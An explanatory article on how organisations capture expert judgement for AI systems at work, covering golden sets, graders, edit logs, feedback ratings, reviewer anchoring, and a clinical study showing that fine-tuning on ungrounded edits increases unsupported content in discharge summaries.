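# Expert corrections, disputed cases and the cost of errors in AI-assisted enterprise work

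## How expert judgement reaches a model at work

Many organisations now give part of their desk work to large language models, which are programs trained on text to write new text on request. A hospital may have one draft the note that follows a consultation, and a finance department may have one check expense claims against company policy. A general-purpose model has learned a good deal about medicine and accounting, but nothing about what a particular hospital or finance department counts as good work. The experts who already do the job know this, but they have seldom written it all down. They reveal what they know when they correct the model's output, when they disagree over a case and somebody has to decide it, and when they say which mistakes would be serious.

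Teams still rely mostly on people to check a model's work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or on trial. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks of several steps. Of the 31 respondents who described how they check outputs, 74% relied on human review, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed test set. The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the figures as estimates of how common each practice is. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly found that the practitioners it studied, who evaluate products built on language models, would like automated evaluation but for now rely on intuition, users' feedback and expert assessment.

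### From draft to record

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the clinical note, so the doctor does not have to dictate it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how the software processes the captured conversation in several computational stages and generates a draft for the clinician to review. The clinician edits and signs the draft, and the signed note enters the patient's record, where the next doctor will read it as fact. Cardiologists who tried such a tool report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that it once turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, which is Dutch for plant care. A clinician is unlikely to sign a note with that mistake in it, but other mistakes look like ordinary medicine. The cardiologists say that whoever signs the note is responsible for it.

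*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians looked for real information wrongly included or attributed, missing information, invented information and bias. They scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody caught it. A draft that included a planned referral to the spine clinic but omitted the appointment itself scored 1. A draft with an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, scored 4. Of the rated drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error scored 4 or 5. The physicians were volunteers and the software dates from 2024, so the rate may not apply to current products.

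A *correction* is any edit, rejection, label or written comment in which an expert says or shows how an output should differ. Scribe software generates corrections as a by-product, since the physician has to edit the draft anyway. In the 960 notes for which the vendor had figures, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes unchanged. Some of those 143 drafts were presumably fine and others may have gone unread, but the record looks the same in both cases.

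The pilot could not show where physicians would have disagreed, because only the physician who conducted the visit rated each draft. One physician gave a 3 to a draft that left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living. A colleague might have given it a 1, or might not have considered the omission an error. A *disputed case* is one on which qualified experts give different verdicts. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, which is weak evidence that some drafts would have been disputed, though differences between specialties may explain part of the gap.

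Expense claims go through a similar process, but the result is much shorter. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, describes the steps in its help page *Use Policy Agent for approvals*. The software compares the claim with the employer's written policy, using details such as the receipt, merchant and list of attendees. It then recommends approval, rejection or human review, and cites the policy text it relied on. The employer can let it approve some claims on its own, such as those under $1,000. A human reviewer decides the rest, and can override the recommendation or give it a thumbs up or down. The expense's activity feed records the recommendation, any override and the version of the policy in force at the time.

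An override is plainly a correction, but an approval is harder to interpret. Ramp's engineering post *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* reports that finance teams are often lenient and approve claims that are reasonable but not quite within policy. If Ramp had treated every approval as the right answer, its software could have become too lenient as well, so Ramp's own staff reviewed a separate set of claims and determined the correct decision for each from the information in the system. Two careful reviewers can still disagree because they have different information. For example, a manager who knows that a client dinner saved a contract might approve it even though it was slightly over the limit, while a Ramp employee who has only the receipt and the policy would reject it.

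The expensive error in this workflow is a bad claim that the software approves by itself, because no reviewer will see it. Ramp says the agent handles more than 65% of the company's own approvals without a person, but gives no error rate with that figure. A needless review takes a few minutes of somebody's time, so the two errors need to be weighted separately.

### Golden sets, graders and rewards

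An organisation has to store expert judgement to use it more than once. It usually does this with a *golden set*, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs or verdicts that its experts have approved as the standard. OpenAI's guide to testing models gives a small example, in which a help desk wants a model to sort support tickets into Hardware, Software and Other. The golden set has three tickets that a person has labelled: a monitor that will not turn on is Hardware, a user who cannot quit a text editor is Software, and a request for restaurants in Cleveland is Other.

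The model labels each ticket, and a short program checks whether its label matches the human one. That program is a *grader*, which can be any person, program or model that scores an output. Running the model on the tickets and scoring its labels is an *evaluation*, which measures how well the system does the task without changing it. Three easy tickets show very little about how well the system works. A ticket about a docking station that stopped working after a driver update would be a better test, but the help desk would first have to decide which label is right. Such a ticket is an *edge case*, one that the written rules do not clearly decide or that rarely comes up.

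Longer outputs can't be graded by matching alone. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* describes a hypothetical company that wants a model to decide which receipts to audit. The company starts without approved answers, so it runs its receipts through a rough first version of the system and has its accounting experts correct the results. The corrected results become the golden set, and eighteen graders compare the system's output with it. Some check for an exact match, as with the total on the receipt. Others measure how similar two pieces of text are, which suits merchant names. The rest are language models given instructions such as scoring an output 0 if any purchased item is missing.

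One of those model graders marks outputs against a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria that are often weighted. The rubric gives one point for each of four audit rules that the system applied correctly, three points for the final decision, and further points for the quality of the reasoning. The stated maximum is ten, but the wording gives three points for *each* of three aspects of the reasoning, so a literal reading allows sixteen. A human marker would ask what was meant, but a model grader returns a score without asking.

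OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* describes the weaknesses of each kind of grader. Simple metrics miss nuance. Human experts give the best judgements, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Model graders are cheap, but they tend to favour longer answers, and the order in which answers appear can change the result.

The same score can also serve as a *reward*, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Grading errors matter more in this case because training builds them into the model. A grader that scores long answers too highly will make an evaluation report misleading, but if its score is the reward, the model itself will become long-winded.

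### Three ways to change a model after release

The easiest way to give a model an expert's correction is to add it to the prompt, the standing text that can accompany every request. The correction can be a rule ("do not list a medication that nobody mentioned") or a worked example. The model's weights, the numbers that its training produced, stay the same, and anyone can read or undo the change to the prompt. Ramp's system works this way. When an employer disagrees with a recommendation, the employer rewrites the ambiguous passage of the expense policy, and the software uses the new text from then on.

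*Supervised fine-tuning* changes the model's weights. The organisation gathers pairs, each consisting of an input *x* and an approved output *y*. Training then adjusts the weights to make the approved outputs more probable, by increasing the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the pairs. The model learns to imitate everything in the approved outputs. If a clinician added a laboratory result that the model never received, training on the edited note pushes the model towards writing such results without being given them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) investigate this danger in *Actionable Feedback*.

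*Reinforcement learning* needs a grader but no approved output. The model writes its own attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This increases the expected reward, which is the average score over the outputs the model tends to write. The method suits work in which an expert can recognise a good answer more easily than write one. It depends entirely on the grader, because the model gets no other information about what the experts wanted.

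In practice, organisations mostly convey expert judgement to models through instructions alone. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models without further training, five used supervised fine-tuning, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, for scientific discovery. The teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, much of which has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Fine-tuning has since become less available too. OpenAI closed its self-serve service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and set 6 January 2027 as the last day for existing customers to start new jobs. The software vendor Tessl notes that organisations can still use managed services from Google and Amazon, or models with openly available weights. But a typical organisation will convey expert judgement to the model through instructions, and will otherwise use it in the tests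 that show whether those instructions work.

### OpenAI's advice to businesses

The best-known short guide to building those tests is *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (November 2025), a primer for business leaders from OpenAI, which sells the models. It divides the work into specifying, measuring and improving.

To specify the system, a small team of technical staff and domain experts writes down its purpose in plain terms, lists each decision it must make, and defines success for each. The team uses this to build a golden set of dozens of examples. It also reviews 50 to 100 outputs from an early version, sorts the failures by type and counts each type. To measure performance, the team tests the system under conditions close to real use and includes rare cases where an error would be serious. A model may do some of the grading if an expert regularly audits it. To improve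 the system, the organisation logs inputs, outputs and outcomes, samples the logs on a schedule, and automatically sends ambiguous or high-stakes cases to experts. It adds their verdicts to the evaluation and uses them to guide changes to the prompts, tools or model.

This advice is sensible, but the primer reports no experiment and no comparison between firms that followed the steps and firms that did not. OpenAI concedes in it that "definitive processes have yet to emerge". Pan and colleagues provide some independent evidence that the loop is at least practicable. They found teams in human resources, infrastructure and analytics that had arrived at much the same routine of starting with a golden set, collecting what users do, and expanding the set with expert review. Their finding does not show that the routine catches the errors that matter.

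Two of the steps, finding errors by review and choosing which cases to send to experts, are harder than they sound. A review of 100 outputs will expose the common failures, but an error that occurs in 1% of outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. And before a system can send ambiguous or costly cases to an expert, it has to recognise them. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study have a model grader state its confidence in each output, and they send the low-scoring outputs to experts. Ramp rejects confidence scores on the ground that a model will answer 70 or 80% almost regardless of the case, and it uses three verdicts instead: approve, reject and needs review. Neither method catches a mistake in an output that the model is confident is correct. The teams that use confidence scores guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the high-scoring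 outputs, which seems more important than the choice between scores and categories.

The advice has lasted better than the tools. In June 2026, less than seven months after the primer appeared, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its evaluation platform on 30 November and pointed customers to another product. A firm that keeps its golden set in its own files can move it to another tool.

The primer also treats the golden set as a record of what the most skilled experts think great work looks like, as though they all agreed. An organisation that adopts the method therefore still has to settle who decides when two experts differ over a draft. It also has to settle which corrections to trust, since an expert may approve a draft out of leniency or leave a note unchanged without having read it. It needs an *error cost* for each kind of mistake, which is the loss if nobody catches it, measured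 in money or on a severity scale like the one at Davis. And it has to choose how much work to review, because experts' time is a *review cost* whether or not they find a mistake. Experts can leave even a small request unfinished. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess 20 drafts, using a form that took a median of 38 seconds, and after repeated reminders the median physician had assessed 11.

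## How organisations collect corrections from experts

The easiest corrections to collect are those an expert would make anyway, such as a doctor's edits to a draft, because software only has to store both versions and compare them. Other methods require extra effort from experts, from clicking a thumbs-down button to spending an afternoon labelling. None of these methods gives an organisation a complete list of the model's mistakes.

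### Edits made in the course of work

An edit log records what changed, but not why. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a model's draft, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions. Across both kinds of editing, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions and 9 rewordings, but only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. One doctor corrected a draft's claim that the surgery involved no needle. Another deleted a sentence about drowsiness caused by the medication, which was more than he wanted to tell a patient but not obviously wrong. A model trained to treat both changes as corrections of errors would stop mentioning drowsiness to anyone. An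 edit may also add a fact that the model could not have known. Jeong and colleagues call such edits ungrounded.

Written instructions do not always include the missing reason. One doctor, faced with the same false statement about needles, told the model only to remove the first sentence. When a draft needed changing, doctors who gave instructions also took longer, averaging 85 seconds against 52 seconds for writing an answer from scratch, though the doctors' unfamiliarity with the method may explain part of the difference.

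Edits depend on the editor as well as the draft. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited notes from AI scribes. Most (175) were moderate editors, 28 made very large changes, and four left their drafts almost untouched. Specialty did not explain the differences. The heavy editors changed about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate ones. If all the clinicians wrote similar numbers of notes, those 28 would account for more than half of these changes in a log of everyone's edits, and a model trained on that log would mostly learn their preferences. Some of these preferences are worth learning, but only for drafts written for the person who holds them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to how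 individual physicians communicate improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

Editing also takes more effort than the log shows, because most of the work is reading. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content in 24 AI-drafted reports but reported no significant time saving, because they still had to verify everything. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a larger study, of 10,679 replies to patients, in which access to drafts increased reading time and did not change the time spent replying. The ophthalmologists spent 50 seconds on a draft they edited, about as long as they took to write an answer themselves.

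### Accepted and rejected drafts

Some systems record only whether the expert used the draft. This takes no extra effort from the expert, but it doesn't show why a draft was rejected. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts their system offered. The system wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply, so its record of unused drafts doesn't separate the bad ones from those nobody needed.

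Even when a clinician replies, discarding the AI's draft is a poor sign that the draft contained an error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded 1,438. A model grader that could consult similar past replies flagged errors in 307 of the drafts, so clinicians discarded at least 1,131 in which it found none. The grader does miss errors. In a check of 100 drafts, a physician found problems in 57 and the grader in 36. But the researchers chose half of that sample from drafts that a grader had flagged, so it probably overstates the error rate, and even a rate of 57% would not explain why clinicians discarded 92%. Many of them presumably preferred to write their own reply.

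Clinicians' acceptance of a draft is a somewhat better signal, though far from a guarantee. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 flagged errors each, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Subtle omissions were more common in the drafts they used, probably because a reader has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

### What an unedited output means

An output that nobody edited, like the untouched notes at Davis, may be right or merely unread. It may also contain a mistake that the expert noticed but did not think worth fixing. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Experts notice 60 of the wrong ones, fix 40 and leave 20 as too minor. The error rate calculated from the edit log is then 4%, when the true rate is 10%. If the organisation adds the 960 unedited outputs to its golden set as approved work, 60 of them, or one in sixteen, will be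 wrong.

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that experts notice and the share of noticed errors that they fix:

0.10 × 0.60 × 0.67 ≈ 0.04

The log records only the experts' edits. If the experts become busier and fix 20 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 40, the recorded error rate falls from 4% to 2% and the model appears to have improved. The recorded rate can also be too high. If the experts fix 40 errors but also reword 150 correct outputs to suit their taste, and the organisation counts every edited output as an error, the rate rises to 19%. To find the true rate, somebody also has to check outputs that nobody edited, and choosing which ones to check is a separate problem.

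Experts who fix 40% of errors may even be doing well. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical information service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. This was a simulation, and the physicians might take more care with their own patients, though they would also have less time.

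People catch some kinds of error more often than others, so their corrections give a skewed picture of the errors a model makes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If a model made 50 errors of each kind, reviewers like these would report about 41 wrong digits and 16 misapplied rules, and the organisation would wrongly conclude that digits were its main problem. Experts should know the rules better than online workers do, but they too will find a typing error easier to spot than a misjudgement.

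The corrections also depend on who reviews the outputs. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. An organisation that relies on volunteered feedback collects corrections that reflect the volunteers' standards, and it usually knows little about how the volunteers differ from everyone else.

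### Thumbs and ratings at NVIDIA

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click and records only whether the user was satisfied. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip and software company NVIDIA used such ratings. Its internal assistant, NVInfo, serves more than 30,000 employees. About 800 of them use it each week, and together they ask about 2,000 questions. A model called the router assigns each question to one of seven specialised components. The system then rewrites the question as search terms, retrieves documents and composes an answer.

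Over three months, the team collected 729 thumbs up and 495 thumbs down. At 2,000 questions a week, that is roughly one rating for every twenty questions. Employees could add a reason, but most did not, so the team had to work out for itself what had gone wrong.

It attributed 26 of the 495 complaints (5.25%) to the router. In one case, an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada offers, and the router sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The team also read 250 complaints by hand and found ten badly rewritten questions, including one from an employee in the Netherlands whose question about pay day had become a search for pay dates in the United States. The team estimated a rate of 3.2% from this sample, or about 16 of the 495, although ten in 250 is 4%. The other 453 complaints went into a category called "Other Errors",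 so completely fixing both the routing and rewriting faults would have dealt with fewer than one complaint in ten.

To find examples for retraining the router, the team used a model grader, which flagged 140 questions as misrouted, but only 32 of them were. Shukla and colleagues write that the grader detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but they do not show the calculation, and 77% is also the share of its flags that were false. The team added the 32 corrected cases to 729 others. The thumbs-up count was also 729, so the team seems to have assumed that questions with a thumbs-up were routed correctly. This is a reasonable guess, but an employee who asks about vacation days usually does not know the answer and may give a thumbs-up to a wrong one.

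After removing duplicates, the team had 685 examples. It used 60% of them to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights and kept the rest for testing. The retraining produced a smaller and faster router, but not a more accurate one, as the results below show.

| Router | Correct on the test | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 70 billion weights | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Small model, untrained | 14% | 0.08 s |
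| Small model, prompt-tuning only | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |

The team had even less material for the rewriting step. It chose four of the ten failures as patterns, and a much larger model generated 5,000 artificial examples from them. A small model fine-tuned on most of these examples scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the large model it was meant to replace, and cut the time for this step from 1.9 seconds to 1.1. But the test questions were also artificial, so the 3.7-point gain may not carry over to questions from real employees.

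Together the two changes cut about one second from a response time of about twelve. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether employees gave fewer thumbs down afterwards, which would have been the most direct evidence that the feedback had improved the answers. They acknowledge that few employees gave ratings and that this biased the sample. They also found that reading complaints by hand took too long to continue at scale, and that privacy rules prevented them from storing complete questions and answers. NVIDIA sells the tools the team used, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

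### Written comments

A written comment takes longer than a click, but it can explain what was wrong. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, used such comments. The team read dozens of conversations and wrote a free-form note on anything that looked wrong. A language model grouped the notes into types of failure, and the team counted how often each type occurred. Three types accounted for more than 60% of the problems. One was the handling of dates, such as when a customer asked for a tour "two weeks from now". The team raised the assistant's success rate on dates from 33% to 95%. Husain, who advises companies on this kind of work, does not say how many conversations the percentages are based on.

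He also warns that experts change their standards as they review. Following earlier research by Shankar and colleagues, he calls this criteria drift. Phillip Carter, who worked with him on an AI feature at the software company Honeycomb, said that seeing a model's reasoning made him realise he was judging certain cases inconsistently. Even a single reviewer's later comments may therefore contradict their earlier ones.

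Organisations can also feed written comments back to a system without retraining the model. In *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, the data software company Databricks explains how it does this in its Knowledge Assistant, which answers questions from a customer's documents. In its example, the assistant recommends a function that exists in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the customer's staff prefer. An expert writes that the answer should be compatible with PostgreSQL, and the assistant stores the comment. When somebody later asks how to find the difference between two dates in SQL, the assistant retrieves the comment and applies it.

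The software must determine which future questions the comment applies to and which part of the system should use it. A preference for PostgreSQL should affect every question about SQL but not a question about charting tools. In this example, the comment changes both the search for documents and the writing of the answer, because an assistant that retrieved the wrong manual would be unlikely to give the right answer.

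Databricks tested the method on questions about its own documentation. Its researchers used a fixed set of expert expectations to write short comments on a few of the assistant's answers. Two model graders then scored the assistant's answers to questions it had not seen. With up to 32 comments, the score for meeting the expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. The score for completeness, which compares each answer with a reference answer, rose by 12 percentage points.

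The low starting score is unsurprising, since nobody had told the assistant about the expectations. The comments came from the same expectations that the grader then checked, so the jump to 80% mainly shows that the assistant can apply an instruction to new questions. That is still useful, and the gain in completeness suggests that the comments did not reduce the answers' factual content. But Databricks compared its assistant with systems that had received no feedback. A harder comparison would have been an ordinary assistant with the same expectations in its prompt, since 32 short comments would easily fit there.

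The researchers work for Databricks, and the method is a selling point of its Agent Bricks product. Another vendor, Weights & Biases, has since overstated the evidence. Its guide *Training AI agents with human feedback* refers to improvements "within weeks of deploying" the mechanism, although Databricks had reported an offline test with comments written for the purpose. The guide does include sensible warnings that experts giving real feedback get tired and disagree with one another, and that a company needs to date its stored comments so that it can retire them when a policy changes.

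### Labelling sessions and anchoring

In a labelling session, experts set aside time to judge a batch of outputs, usually with the model's answer in front of them. This is the most expensive channel, but the organisation can include outputs that nobody complained about and ask experts for more than a verdict. Anterior makes software that helps health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) explains that Anterior's clinicians see the patient's record and the relevant guidelines beside the model's decision. They mark the decision right or wrong and, if it is wrong, choose the type of failure. They can also propose knowledge that the model lacked, such as a scoring system it could not look up, and the company tests the proposal before releasing it. Lovejoy, who was then Anterior's head of clinical AI, reports that F1, a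 score that falls with both false alarms and misses, rose from 95.73% to 99.24% in eight weeks with one customer, but he gives no sample size.

Showing experts the model's answer saves them time, but it also influences them. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, so an expert who corrects a draft may accept something they would not have written themselves. *The LLM Effect* (2024) measured this with expert annotators who assigned topics to transcripts. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. A golden set built from the labels made with suggestions would therefore give the model a much higher score than one built from the labels made alone, even though the model's labels were no better.

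Some of that rise may have been genuine improvement, because people working from scratch miss things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text for what they revealed about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. Their labels were nearly always right, but they often missed about half of the cases identified in a later, more careful review. The researchers calculated this on texts where people and models had disagreed, so the annotators probably did better on the rest. Still, an expert who changes an answer after seeing the model's may have noticed a real omission, though agreement figures alone don't show how often that happened.

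The ophthalmologists' study provides clearer evidence of experts lowering their own standard. One doctor would normally tell patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. The draft said one week, and the doctor left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". The edit log therefore recorded the answer as needing no change. Other doctors at the hospital, who did not know how each answer had been produced, still rated the edited drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than the answers written from scratch. The edited drafts were nearly four times as long, which may have raised their ratings. Anchoring can therefore make an organisation's record of what its experts believe less accurate even when patients receive better answers.

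*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied crowdworkers, so it leaves open whether domain experts are less susceptible. The results for the topic annotators and the ophthalmologists suggest that expertise is at best a partial defence. The design of the form also matters. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. Those participants let more errors through, apparently to avoid the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A form with a single "wrong" button will therefore collect more corrections, including more mistaken ones.

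The most direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the model's answer until the expert has given their own, as *WhoSaidIt* did. The expert can then compare the two and correct any omission, and the record shows both the original judgement and the change. This loses most of the time a draft would save, so few organisations could use it for everyday work. It makes more sense for a golden set, where an anchored label would distort every later evaluation.

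## Which corrections a model should learn from

A doctor who edits a draft note may correct a dose, add a test result and reword two phrases she dislikes. A model trained on the signed note learns from all these changes, but only some are worth teaching. Jeong and colleagues therefore divide each edited note into *atomic edits*. An atomic edit is the smallest change to a draft that serves a single purpose of the person editing. If the doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee" in three places, she makes one atomic edit, because all three changes have the same reason. If she also deletes the next sentence because it repeats an earlier one, that is a separate edit, even though the two changes are next to each other.

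### Clinical, grounded and general edits

The researchers classify each atomic edit in three ways. A *clinical* edit changes the medical content of the note, while a non-clinical one changes only its format, order or wording. A clinical edit is *grounded* if the material the model received supports it, and *ungrounded* otherwise. An edit is *general* (the researchers say "global") if most clinicians would make it, and *personal* if it reflects one clinician's preferences.

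Suppose a model drafts this note from the transcript of a consultation: "Patient reports a cough for two weeks. Started on an antibiotic. Return if no better." In the transcript, the patient says that she has been coughing for three weeks and that it keeps her awake, and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin. After the consultation, the doctor looks at an X-ray, makes five atomic edits to the draft and signs this version: "Pt reports a cough for three weeks, which keeps her awake. Started on amoxicillin. Chest X-ray clear. Return if no better."

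| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two weeks" becomes "three weeks" | Yes | Yes | General |
| "an antibiotic" becomes "amoxicillin" | Yes | Yes | General |
| Adds that the cough keeps her awake | Yes | Yes | Arguably personal |
| Adds "Chest X-ray clear" | Yes | No | Probably general |
| "Patient" becomes "Pt" | No | Does not apply | Personal |

Most style edits are personal, but clinical edits can be too, because clinicians differ in how much medical detail they include and how cautiously they word a diagnosis.

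The same distinctions apply outside medicine. An expense auditor might reject a claim the software had approved. Her reason might be that the receipt is for a different amount, which the software could have detected. She might instead remember warning the employee about similar claims last month, which is information the software did not have. Both rejections may be right, but only the first shows how the software could do better with the information it has.

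### How a true statement teaches a model to make things up

Training a model on the signed note can be harmful even though this patient's X-ray really was clear. The model learns that "Chest X-ray clear" is likely to follow a transcript in which nobody mentions an X-ray result.

Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a model on 1,000 such notes about coughs, all of them true. Doctors added a clear X-ray result to 300 of the notes and a result showing pneumonia to 50, but nothing in the transcripts indicates which patients had an X-ray. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the probabilities that fit these notes best, which are 30% for a clear X-ray and 5% for pneumonia. If the model writes text at those rates, it will report an X-ray result for about 350 of the next 1,000 patients, whether or not they had one. If doctors recorded every X-ray, 65% of patients never had one, so about 228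 of the 350 results will describe an X-ray that did not take place.

These errors are also hard to catch, because "Chest X-ray clear" is an ordinary thing to read in a note about a cough.

An organisation can still use ungrounded edits to find out what information its drafting software lacks. If doctors keep adding X-ray results, the organisation could connect the software to the system that stores them. The same edits would then be grounded, and the model could learn from them safely.

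### How often clinicians add information the model never had

Jeong and colleagues looked for ungrounded edits in 30,000 encounters that clinicians had documented with a commercial AI scribe between 2023 and 2026. The encounters came from several American institutions and more than 50 specialties. The researchers studied the clinician's assessment and plan in each note and estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

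That estimate is less precise than the size of the collection suggests. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 notes and confirmed 80% of the cases, and multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With only 20 notes reviewed, the confirmed share could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%, which would put the estimate between roughly a third and a little over half. The calculation also assumes that the notes the model did not flag contained no ungrounded edits, so any it missed would raise the figure. Even a third would be a serious problem for anyone who trains on signed notes without checking them.

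### The discharge summary experiment

Hospitals and vendors do not publish real edits like these, so the researchers built a substitute training set from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. They used 5,821 admissions and focused on the section of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay.

Three small open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters) drafted this section from the patient's earlier notes. A much larger model, GPT-5.5, then acted as the clinician and edited each draft, first the medical content and then the style, to match the summary a real clinician had written for that patient. The edits were therefore artificial, but the facts they added came from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners who checked 25 of the edits judged all of them reasonable and found that 21 agreed with the clinician's summary. The other four did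 not change any medical content.

GPT-5.5 also served as the *tagger*, which split each edited summary into atomic edits and classified them. The researchers compared its labels with experts' labels.

| Distinction | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150 edits) | 63% |
| General or personal | 52% (13 of 25 edits) | 64% |

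The figures for groundedness are for edits to Gemma's drafts, and those for the other two models were similar. The last row is the weakest result. The researchers had chosen about equal numbers of edits that the tagger labelled general and personal, so random guessing would have agreed with the experts about half the time. The 78% for groundedness is better, but the tagger labelled about two thirds of the clinical edits as grounded, so a program that labelled every edit grounded might have scored not much lower.

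The researchers then fine-tuned each small model on its edited summaries. They measured how closely the new summaries matched the clinicians' summaries, and how much of the new summaries' content was supported by the patient's earlier notes. For part of this test, they had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries so that guessing those claims would not raise a model's score.

Training on the raw edits brought the output of all three models closer to the experts' notes. On a 0-to-1 score for shared medical terms, Gemma rose from 0.229 to 0.359, Qwen from 0.253 to 0.380 and Llama from 0.290 to 0.363. But all three also wrote more unsupported content. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, Gemma fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Qwen from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama from 2.92 to 1.95. An organisation that measured only the match with its experts' notes would have seen the improvement and missed the loss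 of accuracy.

Unsupported content also increased for every model on every measure when the researchers trained the models directly on summaries that clinicians had written themselves, so the simulated editing was not the only cause. Clinicians draw on what they saw and heard, and a model that imitates their writing without that information fills in details it has no source for.

### Removing the edits a model cannot learn from

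To filter the training data, the researchers reversed every edit that the tagger had labelled ungrounded. They deleted the additions, restored the deletions and put back the original wording where a clinician had replaced it. They left the rest of the edited summary unchanged.

| Measure | Before training | Raw edits | Grounded edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared medical terms (0 to 1) | 0.253 | 0.380 | 0.371 |
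| Clinician's statements covered | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| Statements that earlier notes support | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 1.94 | 3.32 |

Filtering kept about 93% of the gain in shared medical terms and avoided most of the loss in accuracy. The model also wrote longer summaries, about 220 words instead of 109, so brevity does not explain its accuracy. The tagger disagreed with the experts on about one edit in five, so the filter evidently does not have to be perfect. As the researchers removed a larger share of the ungrounded edits, the share of supported content rose steadily, while the match with clinicians' summaries hardly changed.

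Removing the personal edits led Qwen and Llama to write the best-supported summaries of all, but their match with clinicians' notes improved less. The smaller gain is unsurprising because the tagger could barely tell personal edits from general ones, so the filter must have removed many useful corrections. An organisation that wants one model for all its staff has good reason to leave out personal edits, but it would need a better way to recognise them. It could check whether several clinicians make the same change, if its edit log records who made each edit.

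Eight nurse practitioners then compared pairs of summaries, one pair for each of ten admissions. Each pair showed a summary by the original model beside one by a fine-tuned model, in random order and labelled only A and B. For each pair, three of the nurse practitioners judged which summary the earlier notes supported better.

| Fine-tuned on | Better than original | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
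| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Grounded edits | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Grounded and general edits | 5 | 1 | 4 |

This supports the main result that training on raw edits makes summaries less reliable and that filtering prevents most of the damage. Ten admissions are too few to choose between the two filters. The nurse practitioners judged only whether the notes supported each summary, so the comparison does not show which summaries would most help the next doctor.

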